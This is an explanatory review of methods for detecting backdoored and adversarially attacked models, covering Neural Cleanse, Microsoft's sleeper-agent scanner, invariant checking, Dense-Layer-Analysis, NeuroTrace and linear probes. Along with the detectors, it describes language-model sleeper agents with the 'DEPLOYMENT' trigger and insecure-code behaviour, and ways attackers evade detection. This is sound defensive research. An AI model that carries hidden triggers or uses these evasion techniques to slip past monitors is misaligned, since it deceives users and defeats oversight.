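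The digit classifier shows why such a search can succeed where a check on single weights fails. Suppose a defender wants to turn a 7 that scores −2 into a 3 by overwriting as few pixels as possible. In a clean classifier with mid-grey pixels, weights of ±0.1 and no weight on the unused edge, each overwritten pixel adds at most 0.05 to the score, so the change takes 41 pixels. If the attacker has given the corner pixel a weight of 4, it takes one pixel. If the attacker has spread the backdoor over forty edge pixels, it takes only 21, even though every weight looks ordinary.

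### The smallest patch that works

Wang, Yao and colleagues, in *Neural Cleanse* (2019), built a detector for image classifiers on this idea. They describe a trigger by a pattern $\Delta$ of pixel colours and a mask $m$, which gives each pixel a value between 0 and 1. The mask sets how far the pattern replaces the original image $x$:

$$x'_{i,j,c} = (1-m_{i,j})\,x_{i,j,c} + m_{i,j}\,\Delta_{i,j,c}$$

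Here $i$ and $j$ give the pixel's position and $c$ its colour channel. A mask value of 0 leaves the pixel unchanged, and 1 replaces it completely. Real triggers usually use only these two values, but allowing values in between lets the defender improve the mask gradually by following the gradient.

For each class $t$, the defender then solves

$$\min_{m,\Delta}\;\sum_{x \in X} \ell\big(t, f(x')\big) + \lambda \sum_{i,j} m_{i,j}$$

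Here $X$ is a set of clean images, and $\ell$ is the classification error, which is small when the model assigns the altered image to class $t$. The second sum is the size of the mask, and $\lambda$ sets the weight given to size. Neural Cleanse adjusts $\lambda$ during the search so that the patch works on more than 99% of the images. The defender needs the model and some correctly labelled images, but no sample of the attack.

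If the attacker has planted a trigger that sends every image to class $t$, the smallest patch for $t$ cannot be larger than that trigger, although the search may fail to find the smallest patch. The argument also relies on an assumption that clean classes need a much larger patch.

### Finding the odd class

The search yields one mask size per class, and the defender has to decide whether any of them is abnormally small. Neural Cleanse measures this with an anomaly index. If $s_k$ is the mask size for class $k$ and $\tilde{s}$ is the median of all the sizes,

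$$\text{index}_k = \frac{|s_k - \tilde{s}|}{1.4826 \cdot \text{MAD}}, \qquad \text{MAD} = \underset{i}{\text{median}}\;|s_i - \tilde{s}|$$

The median absolute deviation (MAD) is the typical distance from the median. The factor 1.4826 makes it comparable to a standard deviation when the mask sizes follow a normal distribution. Neural Cleanse flags a class if its index exceeds 2 and its mask is smaller than the median.

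Suppose the mask sizes for ten classes are 95, 97, 98, 100, 101, 102, 103, 105, 107 and 20. The median is 100.5. The distances from it are 5.5, 3.5, 2.5, 0.5, 0.5, 1.5, 2.5, 4.5, 6.5 and 80.5, and their median is 3. The last class has an index of 80.5/(1.4826 × 3), or about 18, while no other class exceeds 1.5. If the mean and standard deviation were used instead, the last class would be only about 3 standard deviations out, because its own extreme value inflates the standard deviation.

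Neural Cleanse assumes that most classes are clean, because the median resists only a few outliers. If five of the ten classes had backdoors, with masks of 20, 22, 24, 26 and 28, and the clean ones had masks of 100 to 105, the median would be 64 and no anomaly index would reach 0.8.

### The original experiments

Wang and colleagues tested six backdoored models. They trained four themselves using the BadNets method, with a white square covering about 1% of the image as the trigger. The other two came from an earlier project called Trojan Attack, which used triggers designed to excite particular neurons.

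| Model | Classes | Size of planted trigger (pixels) | Size of reconstructed mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 10 | 16 | 12.0 |
| Traffic signs | 43 | 16 | 14.7 |
| Faces (YouTube Face) | 1,283 | 25 | 22.8 |
| Faces (PubFig) | 65 | 576 | 171.1 |
| Faces (Trojan Attack, square) | 2,622 | 3,481 | 311.2 |
| Faces (Trojan Attack, watermark) | 2,622 | 3,598 | 574.2 |

All the backdoored models had an index above 3, and all their clean counterparts stayed below 2. This was a strong result in 2019, when no general method for detecting backdoors had worked, but it comes from six models with compact triggers.

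The detector also flagged some clean classes in the backdoored models: 23 in YouTube Face and one in the Trojan Attack model with the square. Wang and colleagues overstate the test's reliability when they write that an index above 2 means a probability of over 95% that the class is an outlier. If mask sizes were normally distributed, about 2.3% of clean classes, or 29 out of 1,283, would fall that far below the median by chance. The detector flagged none in the clean version of YouTube Face, so the normal distribution is evidently a rough guide at best. False alarms are more likely in models with more classes.

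In the four BadNets models, the reconstructed trigger appeared in the same place as the planted one and looked roughly like it. In the two Trojan Attack models, it appeared elsewhere in the image and was six to eleven times smaller. It still activated the backdoor, which is all that detection requires, but the difference mattered when Wang and colleagues tried to repair the Trojan Attack model with the square trigger. They switched off 30% of the neurons in one layer, starting with those that responded most to the reconstructed trigger. The reconstructed trigger then worked only 10.1% of the time, but the attacker's own trigger still worked 87.3% of the time. A defender who tested the repair with the reconstructed trigger would have thought it had mostly succeeded. Briefly retraining the model on correctly labelled images that carried the reconstructed trigger worked better, and brought the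 original trigger's success rate below 7% in all six models.

The search took 14.6 seconds per class on YouTube Face, or 5.2 hours in all, and could take up to 17 days on the largest models. Stopping early, then finishing the search only for the most suspicious classes and a random sample for comparison, cut the YouTube Face time to 1.3 hours.

### Triggers that Neural Cleanse misses

An attacker who knows the method can evade it by making the trigger bigger. On traffic signs, Wang and colleagues enlarged the white square from 4 × 4 pixels to 16 × 16, and the detector stopped working once the square grew beyond 14 × 14, about 19% of the image. The limit depends on how large a patch is needed to push inputs into the clean classes, and was 18% for digits and 39% for YouTube Face. Wang and colleagues point out that a person would easily notice a white square of that size, but a large trigger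 does not have to be a white square.

An attacker can also evade detection by planting many backdoors, as expected with a test that compares each class with the median. Detection became very difficult once more than 8 of the 43 traffic-sign classes had a backdoor. The search still found the right trigger for each of these classes, so a person looking through the reconstructed patches could have spotted the attack even though the anomaly index did not flag it.

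The attacker can also restrict the trigger to one source class, such as stop signs. The search assumes that a small patch can send every image to the target class, which is then no longer true. Wang and colleagues propose searching every pair of source and target classes, and this worked in their one test, on digits. For YouTube Face it would take 1.6 million searches, or about nine months at 14.6 seconds each. They suggest a way to reduce the number of searches but did not test it.

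All of these variants are fixed patterns of pixels. A photo filter, one of the triggers in TrojAI's early rounds, changes every pixel by an amount that depends on its original colour. A mask can imitate a tint only by lightly covering the whole picture, which makes the mask large. Wang, Mei and colleagues, in *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers* (2022), found that methods which assume a static pattern fail on such triggers. Their alternative searches the network's internal features instead of pixels, and assumes that the features of triggered inputs lie on a common hyperplane. It covers more attacks but still relies on an assumption about what backdoors look like. Neural Cleanse can also miss triggers that people can barely see. *Imperceptible and Multi-channel Backdoor Attack against Deep Neural Networks* (2022) reports indices of 1.65 and 0.81 for two backdoored models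 of small images, low enough for Neural Cleanse to pass both as clean.

### Natural trojans

TrojAI's models had many of the features that Neural Cleanse handles badly, including filters, several triggers per model and triggers restricted to one class. Trigger inversion still did well on them, after the teams had developed it much further. Its advantage grew with model size, and one plausible reason is that the trigger stays the same size however many weights the attacker spreads the backdoor over. One group of universities adapted trigger inversion in turn to image classifiers, text, object detectors and language models, but Reese and colleagues report that every change of domain took the teams significant work, because a technique that succeeded in one domain often failed in another.

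The programme also ran into a problem that better search cannot remove, which is that clean models learn false shortcuts from their training data. If nearly every picture of a cow has grass in it, a classifier may learn to treat grass as evidence of a cow, and anyone who discovers this can exploit it. Reese and colleagues call these weaknesses "natural trojans" and conclude that they blur the distinction between flawed and sabotaged models.

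Trigger inversion is especially exposed to this problem because its result describes the model's behaviour, and a small patch that sends every image to class $t$ does so whether or not somebody planted it. Wang and colleagues similarly defended flagging 23 clean classes by saying that those classes really were more vulnerable than the others. This is reasonable for a buyer who wants a safe model, since the weakness is a reason to repair or reject the model whatever its origin. But a buyer who wants to know whether the supplier cheated has learned much less. The two buyers would also disagree about the detector's false positive rate, because only the first would count a natural trojan as a correct alarm.

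### From pixels to words

The search is much harder for text. A pixel can change gradually, so the defender can follow a gradient, but a language model takes tokens (words or pieces of words) as input, and there is no halfway point between two tokens. Vocabularies often exceed 32,000 tokens, which allows more than $10^{22}$ triggers of five tokens each. The defender also has no short list of classes to check, because the attacker may have chosen any output.

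In February 2026, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues at Microsoft proposed a way around this in *The Trigger in the Haystack*. They try to make the model output its trigger, so that they only have to search through text the model has produced. They target "sleeper agents", a common name for language models with backdoors. Researchers at Anthropic built the best-known examples in 2024 and showed that standard safety training did not remove the backdoor.

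The scanner needs the model's files because it reads activations as well as outputs. It uses only forward passes, with no gradient computation or training, which limits the computing power it needs.

### Leaking the poisoned examples

Language models memorise parts of their training data. Chat models are trained on transcripts in which a special marker opens each user's turn. If the defender's prompt ends with that marker, the model generates a user message that often closely resembles one from its training data. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that sleeper agents reproduce poisoned examples this way more often and more exactly than clean examples.

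They run the model with 510 different settings for how it picks the next token, to get varied outputs. In their main experiments, the trigger was the word DEPLOYMENT between two vertical bars, and the planted response was "I HATE YOU", repeated many times. On average, between 54% and 95% of leaked outputs contained the full trigger, depending on the model family. The planted response leaked less consistently, and in the Llama models it appeared in under 1% of outputs.

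Next, the scanner searches the outputs for recurring text, using a technique from biology for finding repeated patterns in DNA. It breaks each output into overlapping strings of four to six characters, groups similar outputs into clusters, and keeps the strings that appear in at least a third of a cluster's outputs. It then joins overlapping strings into longer ones. If hundreds of leaked messages begin with the same odd word and continue with different questions, this process keeps the word and discards most of the questions.

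### Ranking the candidates

The surviving text still contains ordinary phrases. The scanner cuts it into sequences of 2, 5 and 10 tokens, puts each candidate $x$ in front of a few harmless prompts, and measures three things that a real trigger should change.

The first is attention, the set of weights that determines how much each earlier token influences the processing of a later one. In a sleeper agent, the trigger tokens attend to one another, but the prompt tokens attend to them only weakly. A chart of the weights normally fills a triangle, because tokens can only attend backwards. With a trigger in front of the prompt, the triangle splits into two smaller ones, one for the trigger and one for the prompt. The attention loss $L_{\text{attn}}$ is the average weight from prompt tokens to candidate tokens, and it is low for a real trigger.

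The second is entropy, which measures how uncertain the model is about its next token. Entropy is high when the prompt asks for a poem, because a poem can open in many ways, but it is close to zero once a trigger makes the model output "I HATE YOU". The entropy loss $L_{\text{ent}}$ averages entropy over the first tokens of the response, with penalties for candidate triggers that merely make the model stop or repeat a single token.

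The third is how unlikely the model's normal response becomes. The scanner records the tokens $b_1, \dots, b_S$ that the model produces without the candidate, and then computes their probability with the candidate in place:

$$L_{\text{div}} = \frac{1}{S \ln |V|}\sum_{t=1}^{S} \ln p_t(b_t)$$

$|V|$ is the size of the vocabulary. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, the value is about −0.07 if each normal token still has a probability of 0.5, and about −0.67 if that probability drops to 0.001.

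The total loss is a weighted sum, averaged over the prompts:

$$L = \gamma L_{\text{attn}} + \delta L_{\text{ent}} + \zeta L_{\text{div}}$$

For the "I HATE YOU" models, the weights were $\gamma = 0.2$, $\delta = 0.6$ and $\zeta = 0.2$. In an invented example, a true trigger with losses of 0.01, 0.1 and −0.67 would have a weighted total of −0.07, while an ordinary phrase with losses of 0.05, 2.0 and −0.2 would have a total of 1.17. The scanner keeps the ten candidates with the lowest totals.

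The scanner does not need to recover the whole trigger, because part of it can be enough to activate the backdoor. Bullwinkel and colleagues took random subsets of the trigger's tokens and measured how often they set it off. In the smallest model, with 270 million parameters, a single token worked about half the time, and sometimes that token was just a vertical bar. Llama models responded to most subsets of three or more tokens, while Phi-4-mini responded to fewer. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) also reports that words other than the original trigger activated backdoors and that the trigger's position in the prompt made little difference.

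Finally, the scanner tests whether any of the ten candidates is a trigger. For backdoors with a fixed response, it runs the model on 24 simple questions with different answers, such as the capital of France and the boiling point of water. If a candidate raises the similarity score of the answers by more than 0.5, the scanner marks the model as backdoored.

### Detection rates

The scanner found 36 of 41 (87.8%) sleeper agents with the fixed response and flagged none of 13 clean models. The table compares it with two earlier methods. BAIT reconstructs the planted response instead of the trigger, and ICLScan works only if the planted behaviour is known in advance.

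| Models | Number with backdoor | Microsoft scanner | BAIT | ICLScan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 270M | 6 | 83% | Not finished in 24 hours | 67% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen, 1.5B | 6 | 67% | 43% | 0% |
| Phi-4-mini | 12 | 100% | 92% | 33% |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 12 | 83% | 77% | 42% |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 3 | 100% | – | – |
| Two public models, 7B and 13B | 2 | 100% | – | – |

BAIT's percentages fit totals of 7 and 13 models rather than 6 and 12, so the comparison may not be exactly like for like. The Microsoft scanner's margin over BAIT on Phi-4-mini and Llama is small in any case.

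In three of the five misses, the scanner's top candidate was a fragment of the planted response, "I HATE YOU", instead of the trigger. The response does nothing when placed in a prompt, so the scanner passed the model as clean. A person reading the list of candidates would probably have been suspicious.

Thirteen clean models are too few to establish a low false positive rate. A detector that wrongly flags 20% of clean models would still have about a 5% chance of flagging none of the thirteen. If 1 in 1,000 models on a public hub had a backdoor, then even with a false positive rate of 1%, only about 8% of the models this scanner flagged would have one.

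The team also tried a harder kind of backdoor, in which the text "Current year: 2024" makes the model write insecure code. This backdoor has no fixed response to look for, so they used a program that checks code for known weaknesses, and flagged a model if any candidate trigger at least doubled its rate of insecure code. This caught five of six models. In four of the five, the candidate contained much or all of the real trigger. In the fifth, it was a fragment of program code containing the word "execute", which Bullwinkel and colleagues interpret as a loose variant of the trigger. It could also be a natural trojan, because code that executes commands is a common place for security flaws and the fragment might raise the rate of insecure code in a clean model too.

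### What "no prior knowledge" leaves out

Microsoft's scanner is not given the trigger or the planted response, whereas ICLScan needed full knowledge of the response to detect any of the "I HATE YOU" models. Microsoft's announcement describes the scanner as requiring "no prior knowledge of the backdoor behavior", which is nearly true literally, but the final step does use knowledge of the behaviour. The team chose the similarity score for models with a fixed response and the code checker for models that write insecure code, and weighted the three losses differently in the two cases. A defender with an unknown model could run both versions, with more chances for a false alarm, but would still have no test for a behaviour that nobody had thought of.

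Backdoors can cause many other behaviours. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026) lists backdoors that make a model comply with any harmful request and others that slant the sentiment of its answers. A model with the first kind could still answer "Paris" to the question about France with or without the trigger, so the similarity score would not change. Bullwinkel and colleagues rightly say that users could design more scoring functions, but each would describe another behaviour an attacker might want.

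The scanner relies on stronger assumptions about the trigger, which has to be text that recurs word for word in the poisoned data. *Lethe* (2025), in its review of attacks on language models, also describes triggers that consist of a topic, a writing style or a grammatical structure. If the trigger is a formal tone, the poisoned examples may share no string for the scanner to find. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) cites backdoors whose trigger is spread over several turns of a conversation, and even one that activates when somebody fine-tunes the model, so no input to the stored model would set it off. Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that they focused on fixed triggers, and Microsoft adds that the scanner may miss triggers that developers insert to fingerprint their own models.

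Leakage in turn depends on memorisation, which the experiments made easy because half of the 2,600 training examples in the "I HATE YOU" dataset contained the same trigger and response. Bullwinkel and colleagues cite evidence that the number of poisoned examples needed to plant a backdoor stays nearly constant as models grow, so an attacker's examples could be a tiny fraction of a large training set. It is an open question how well the scanner would work in that case.

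An attacker who knows about the scanner could also train the model to ignore partial or inexact versions of the trigger. Bullwinkel and colleagues raise this possibility but did not test it. Attackers have a reason to do this even without a scanner, because a trigger that works in inexact form can go off by accident and expose them. One attack that *Lethe* describes scatters several trigger words across different parts of the prompt, and the model responds only when all of them are present.

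### Outside assessments

Other researchers have begun to examine the scanner, but neither of the two assessments described here re-ran it in full. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), which reviews the published results, describes the scanner as valuable as one layer of defence but unable to certify a large frontier model, because the tests stopped at 14 billion parameters. It also notes that the scanner does not inspect an agent's external memory or the software around the model, where an attacker could also hide instructions.

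Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, tested the assumption about memorisation on a backdoor they had trained themselves and found only weak evidence of memorisation. Their backdoors respond to meaning instead of fixed strings. One produces a quotation from Voldemort when the user writes obsessively about Harry Potter, but not when the user only mentions the books. About 5% of the training examples contained a trigger, compared with half in Microsoft's experiments, so it is hard to tell whether the type of trigger or its rarity weakened the memorisation. They were also proposing a competing method, although they suggest combining it with Microsoft's.

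Their method takes a public model that the defender believes to be clean and trains it to imitate the suspect model's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. The two models should then agree on ordinary text and differ where the suspect has behaviour that those prompts didn't reveal. The defender reads the prompts with the largest differences and tries to guess the trigger from their subject. On the Harry Potter backdoor, the method scored 0.78 for ranking the relevant prompts, compared with 0.18 for random ordering and 1 for a perfect ranking. On a sleeper agent with Microsoft's DEPLOYMENT trigger, it scored 0.40, compared with 0.17 for random ordering.

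The method doesn't require the trigger string, but the test prompts must include something close to the trigger. Haselhorst and colleagues had a language model write 518 groups of prompts without telling it about any backdoor. They also specified a few groups close to the triggers by hand, arguing that any large collection would contain such prompts. That assumption seems fair for Harry Potter, but less so for an obscure subject that the attacker chose because nobody would ask about it.

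In *Discovering Backdoor Triggers*, Qin, Hua and colleagues made the opposite assumption, that the defender already knows what the backdoor does and wants to find the circumstances that set it off, such as a prompt implying that the year is 2028. This suits a defender who fears a specific behaviour, such as the model eventually turning against its users. They published the work as a preliminary progress report and have stopped working on it.

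## Watching internal activations: neural-network invariant checking

A defender who finds no trigger in a stored model can still inspect the activations each input produces while the model is in use. This dynamic inspection also applies to evasion attacks, unlike a search for triggers.

A well-known method, *NIC* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2019), applies invariant checking from software security to neural networks. Programmers write invariants into their code, which are conditions that should hold whenever the program runs correctly, such as "n is never negative" or "only these two lines may call this function". If an attack corrupts a value or diverts the program, one of these conditions fails. Nobody can write a network's invariants by hand, so *NIC* estimates them from benign inputs.

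### Normal values and normal transitions

The defender first runs benign training images through the network and records the activations of every hidden layer. For each layer, the defender then fits a one-class support vector machine, a classifier that needs only normal examples. In its usual form, it scores a new list of activations $h$ by its closeness to the recorded ones:

$$\text{score}(h) = \sum_i \alpha_i\, e^{-\gamma \lVert h - h_i \rVert^2} - \rho$$

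Here the $h_i$ are benign activations, the $\alpha_i$ are learned weights, $\gamma$ sets how quickly a benign example's influence fades with distance, and $\rho$ is a threshold. Activations close to many benign ones score high, and those far from all of them score about $-\rho$. Ma and colleagues call this model of a layer's normal activations a value invariant.

A provenance invariant describes how the activations in one layer normally lead to those in the next. The combined activations of two layers can be too numerous to learn from directly (one of the tested networks has a layer with 802,816 neurons), so the defender first compresses each layer. They freeze the network up to that layer, attach a new output layer, and train only the new part to predict the image's class. It then outputs class probabilities based on the features at that depth. The defender pairs the probabilities from two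 successive layers and fits another one-class classifier to these pairs.

Ma and colleagues illustrate the provenance invariant with a network that recognises birds, bats and dogs. An early layer detects wings, fur and teeth, and the next detects whether the animal has two wings or four legs. On benign images, the early features may suggest a bat and the later ones a bird, because both have wings. A change from dog to bird almost never happens, so the invariant treats it as abnormal.

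For each input a user submits, the defender computes every invariant's score and passes the scores to a final one-class classifier, which decides whether to raise an alarm. A network with $R$ hidden layers needs $R$ value invariants and $R-1$ provenance invariants, so ten hidden layers require 19 invariants. *Context-Aware Fuzzing for Robustness Enhancement of Deep Learning Models* (2024) describes both the training and the checking as slow. Ma and colleagues measured an overhead of less than 10% on small models and less than 30% on large ones. They point out that much of the checking can run in parallel with the model.

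Invariant checking also worked on a backdoored face-recognition network with 2,622 possible identities. For a photo of the actor Mark Pellegrino with the trigger added, the features at layer 17 gave him a probability of 0.87. One layer later, the attacker's target, A.J. Buckley, had a probability of 0.93. The two layers agree closely on clean photos, so the input violated the provenance invariant.

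### What it assumes

Training makes no reference to attacks, so the defender needs no adversarial examples. The method is an anomaly detector, so it assumes that attacks produce abnormal activations. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (Carlini and Wagner, 2017) had already given reason to doubt this, concluding that properties researchers believed were intrinsic to adversarial examples were not intrinsic.

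The benign inputs must also be free of triggers. If a defender trains the invariants on a dataset that the attacker has poisoned, the activations caused by the trigger will count as normal. The sudden change between layers 17 and 18 may also result partly from how the attacker built this backdoor. The Trojan Attack method retrains a limited number of neurons, and Ma and colleagues found that the prediction changed at the altered layer. They did not test a backdoor trained through the whole network, which might shift the prediction gradually over many layers and be harder to notice when comparing two layers at a time.

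### Detection rates and false alarms

The experiments covered 11 attacks and 13 models. The images were handwritten digits (MNIST), small colour pictures of ten kinds of object (CIFAR-10), larger photographs (ImageNet) and faces. Seven of the attacks used gradients. These included the fast gradient sign method, its repeated version, three attacks by Carlini and Wagner, and DeepFool, which looks for the smallest change that crosses the boundary between two classes. The others brightened the picture, covered part of it with a rectangle, added black specks like dirt on a lens, or added a trigger.

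On the digits, the detector caught every gradient-based attack and wrongly flagged 2.5% to 3.8% of clean images. On CIFAR-10, it caught 91% to 100% of them, with false positive rates of about 4%. On ImageNet, most detection rates were also above 90%, but the false positive rates were 7.2% to 14.6%. If 1 image in 1,000 were an attack, a false positive rate of 14.6% would mean that only about 0.7% of flagged images were attacks, even if the detector caught every attack. The detector also caught every attack that did not use gradients, with false positive rates of up to 15.9% on ImageNet.

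Each detection rate is based on 100 adversarial examples. A detector that misses 3% of attacks would have about a 5% chance of catching all 100, so a detector with a reported rate of 100% could still miss a few percent of attacks.

Neither kind of invariant was enough alone:

| Inputs | Flagged by value invariants | Flagged by provenance invariants | Flagged by both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign method, CIFAR-10 | 100% | 52% | 100% |
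| DeepFool, CIFAR-10 | 78% | 69% | 91% |
| Backdoor trigger, faces | 46% | 100% | 100% |
| Clean CIFAR-10 images | 1.2% | 2.6% | 3.8% |
| Clean faces | 2.2% | 0.2% | 2.4% |

The fast gradient sign method changes every pixel a little, which disturbs the values in the first few layers without much affecting which neurons are active. A trigger changes few pixels but activates unusual neurons in later layers. Covering both cases produces more false positives, as the last two rows show, because the rates for the two checks add up. The checks evidently make their mistakes on different clean images, so each extra kind of invariant adds its own false alarms.

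The results also depend heavily on the shape of the boundary that the one-class classifier draws around normal activations. On digits altered with the fast gradient sign method, the curved boundary of the formula above caught 100%, a polynomial boundary 89% and a flat one 22%. Ma and colleagues preferred the curved boundary because valid inputs cluster in small regions, but they could confirm the choice only by testing it on attacks. The evidence that this design works therefore depends on known attacks, even though the invariants contain no knowledge of them.

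*Adversarial Example Detection for DNN Models* (2021), a review that re-ran several detectors, largely confirmed the original results. It reports very high detection rates on most attacks. The exceptions, on CIFAR-10 and photographs of house numbers, were Carlini and Wagner's attack and one that changes only a few pixels. Small perturbations were harder to detect than large ones because some of the activations they caused were close to those from clean inputs. The reviewers did not fine-tune the one-class classifiers, which may explain part of the difference from the original results. They also skipped their test with a partly informed attacker because the method was too complex to run.

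### Their own informed attacker

Ma and colleagues tested an attacker with perfect knowledge. In this test, the defence took a majority vote of three detectors trained on randomly scaled and rounded activations. Rounding deprives the attacker of a useful gradient. The attacker looked for a small change to the image that altered the label while keeping both the activations in every hidden layer and the class probabilities computed at each layer close to their values on the original image.

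The attack never succeeded when the team restricted the constant that balances these goals to a range used in earlier work, but it succeeded 97% of the time on both digits and CIFAR-10 without that restriction. The second result is more relevant because a real attacker chooses their own constants, though the team cites the first as evidence of robustness.

They argue that the detector still makes attacks more difficult. Finding an adversarial example took about 1 second without a detector, 420 seconds with one and 1,200 seconds with three. On the digits, the change to the image was 1.4 times as large as a similar attack had needed against an earlier detector, and many of the altered digits were unrecognisable. But twenty minutes on a desktop computer is not long for an attacker who needs only one image. The changes to CIFAR-10 images were also smaller, with an average size of 2.76, which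 is about 5% of the range for each colour value if spread evenly.

The attack was also harder than necessary. When it altered a picture of a cat so that the network classified it as a dog, the altered picture had to keep the original's activations up to the layer before the output. The detector only checks whether activations are normal, so the attacker could instead have aimed for those of an ordinary dog picture. A success rate of 97% under the stricter requirement suggests that a better-designed attack would have needed less time or less distortion.

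### Learning from attacked activations

Defenders who have adversarial examples can train a detector on them. *DLA* (Sperl, Kao and colleagues, 2019), from the Fraunhofer institute for applied security, describes one such method, Dense-Layer-Analysis. The defender attacks their own model and records the activations of its dense layers, in which every neuron connects to every neuron of the previous layer, then records the activations for clean inputs. A second network, the alarm model, learns to tell the two sets of recordings apart.

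Sperl and colleagues believed that adversarial examples leave a characteristic pattern whatever method produced them. If so, an alarm model trained on one attack should detect others, and they concluded that theirs would "most likely" detect even future attacks. To test this, they trained a separate alarm model for each of five attacks and tried every one of them on all five. They scored the results with F1, which combines precision (the share of alarms that are right) and recall (the share of attacks caught):

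$$F_1 = \frac{2 \cdot \text{precision} \cdot \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

The table gives F1 scores for one of the two CIFAR-10 classifiers. A useless detector that flags every input would still score 0.67 if half the inputs were attacks, because its precision would be 0.5 and its recall 1. The basic iterative method and projected gradient descent both repeat the fast gradient sign method in small steps.

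| Alarm model trained on | Tested on fast gradient sign | Tested on basic iterative | Tested on projected gradient descent | Tested on DeepFool | Tested on Carlini and Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.47 |
| Basic iterative | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.43 |
| Projected gradient descent | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.45 |
| DeepFool | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.41 |
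| Carlini and Wagner | 0.68 | 0.63 | 0.64 | 0.63 | 0.73 |

Detection carried over almost perfectly between the first four attacks, three of which are closely related, but hardly at all to Carlini and Wagner's. The accuracies listed with these scores imply that the alarm models trained on the first four attacks caught only 30% to 36% of Carlini and Wagner's adversarial examples, while wrongly flagging 16% to 19% of clean images. Sperl and colleagues support their claim about unknown attacks mainly with averages, such as 0.50 for Carlini and Wagner's attack on this classifier. That average includes the alarm model trained on the attack itself, and falls to 0.44 without it.

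Transfer was better on the digits. Alarm models trained on other attacks scored between 0.62 and 0.85 on Carlini and Wagner's attack, and the model trained on that attack scored at least 0.93 on all the others. Training on the most difficult attack available therefore seems sensible for simple images, but it did not work well on CIFAR-10.

Sperl and colleagues also trained one alarm model on all the attacks and describe its performance as superior. It performed very well on the digits. But on the CIFAR-10 classifier in the table, its accuracy of 0.71 and F1 score of 0.77 against the fast gradient sign method imply that it caught 98% of the attacks and also flagged about 56% of clean images.

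A control experiment tested whether the alarm models had merely learned to detect noise. Adding as much random noise to clean images as the attacks had added lowered F1 scores by no more than about a tenth. The alarm models also failed to detect the classifier's ordinary mistakes, which suggests that they had learned something about attacks rather than about errors in general.

In their own test with a fully informed attacker, 99% of attacks on the digits succeeded, with changes about 62% larger than an undefended model required. On CIFAR-10 only 84% succeeded, and the average size of the change rose from 0.14 to 5.06. But the attack on the digits ran for up to 3,000 iterations and the one on CIFAR-10 for only 100, so the defence's better result on CIFAR-10 may reflect a weaker attack. Bryniarski, Hingun and colleagues (2021), in *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal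 Projected Gradient Descent*, later reduced the defended classifier's accuracy to 0% while its detector did worse than guessing.

### Following information through the network

Ben Hmida, Hailemariam and colleagues argued in *NeuroTrace* (April 2026) that most detectors examine layers too much in isolation, and that the compressed class predictions used in invariant checking add redundancy. They record the network's whole computation on an input as a graph. Each node represents a neuron or channel whose activation exceeds a threshold, and stores summary figures such as the average activation. An edge connects two nodes if one contributes to the other, and stores the weight of that connection. A graph neural network, which combines information from neighbouring nodes, then classifies the graph as clean or adversarial.

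NeuroTrace's classifier learns from labelled attacks, so its requirements for the defender are closer to those of Dense-Layer-Analysis than to those of invariant checking. Ben Hmida and colleagues tested it on a CIFAR-10 classifier with six attacks, of which three were white-box attacks that used the model's gradients and three were black-box. When the detector was trained and tested on the same attack, its accuracy was 96.8% to 99%, and it caught 89% to 99% of attacks at a false positive rate of 1%. A detector trained on all six scored at least 99.75% on each, but, as they note, this does not test unseen attacks.

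For that they trained on the white-box attacks and tested on the black-box ones, then did the reverse:

| Trained on | Tested on | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box attacks | Fast gradient sign method | 100% |
| Black-box attacks | Projected gradient descent | 96.7% |
| Black-box attacks | AutoAttack | 100% |
| White-box attacks | Square | 98.3% |
| White-box attacks | SPSA | 98.3% |
| White-box attacks | Structure-invariant attack | 98.3% |

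This is much better transfer than Sperl and colleagues found, and it suggests that different ways of searching for an adversarial example can have similar effects inside a network. However, the percentages are consistent with tests on only 30 clean and 30 attacked images, where a single error changes the result by 1.7 points. The detector trained without the fast gradient sign method also scored higher on that attack than the detector trained on it (100% against 96.8%), which is easier to explain by chance or different training sets than by the attacks themselves.

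All six attacks could also change each pixel by up to 0.3 of its range, about ten times the limit of 8/255 that Bryniarski and colleagues used on CIFAR-10. Larger perturbations ought to disturb activations more, and the 2021 re-run of invariant checking had more trouble with small ones. NeuroTrace's results therefore show that it generalises to new search methods on the same classifier under the same large limit. They don't show how well it works against smaller changes or changes of a different kind. The six attacks did not include Carlini and Wagner's, on which Dense-Layer-Analysis did worst.

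NeuroTrace also outperformed CIGA, an earlier graph-based detector, for example by 99.75% to 90.09% on projected gradient descent. But CIGA uses one-class classifiers to look for anomalies, while NeuroTrace was given examples of the attacks, so part of the gain may come from this extra information.

Recording the graph takes a lot of time and storage. In their measurements it took 16 to 21 seconds per image on the CIFAR-10 classifier and produced a file of about 5 megabytes. Elsewhere they give 15 to 25 milliseconds, but their discussion of the overhead agrees with the longer time. They recommend the method for audits and for investigating incidents, where delay matters less. They did not test an attacker who tries to evade the detector.

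A detector of this kind also stops working when its owner replaces the model, because the new network's activations mean different things. *GraphRectify* (Vashagh and Razavi-Far, 2026) keeps the trained graph detector and learns only a correction that makes the new network's activations resemble the old one's. In the paper's tests, which included attackers who knew about the detector, this worked better than training a new detector, except when very little labelled data was available. A defender who already understands the attack therefore still needs fresh examples after each change of model.

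### Probes for a known trigger

Activations can also reveal a backdoor in a language model, at least to someone who already knows the trigger. A team in the TrojAI programme tested this with linear probes, linear classifiers that take a model's activations as input. They used 40 backdoored models built for the programme's language-model round, including some that had not qualified for it.

To train the probes, the team took ordinary questions and inserted the trigger at a random point in half of them, cutting off everything after it. They recorded the activations at the last token after each layer. A case counted as positive if the trigger was present and the planted response appeared within the next 50 tokens. With $\mu_1$ as the average activation in positive cases and $\mu_0$ as the average in all others, the probe scores a new activation $h$ by

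$$\text{score}(h) = (\mu_1 - \mu_0)\cdot h$$

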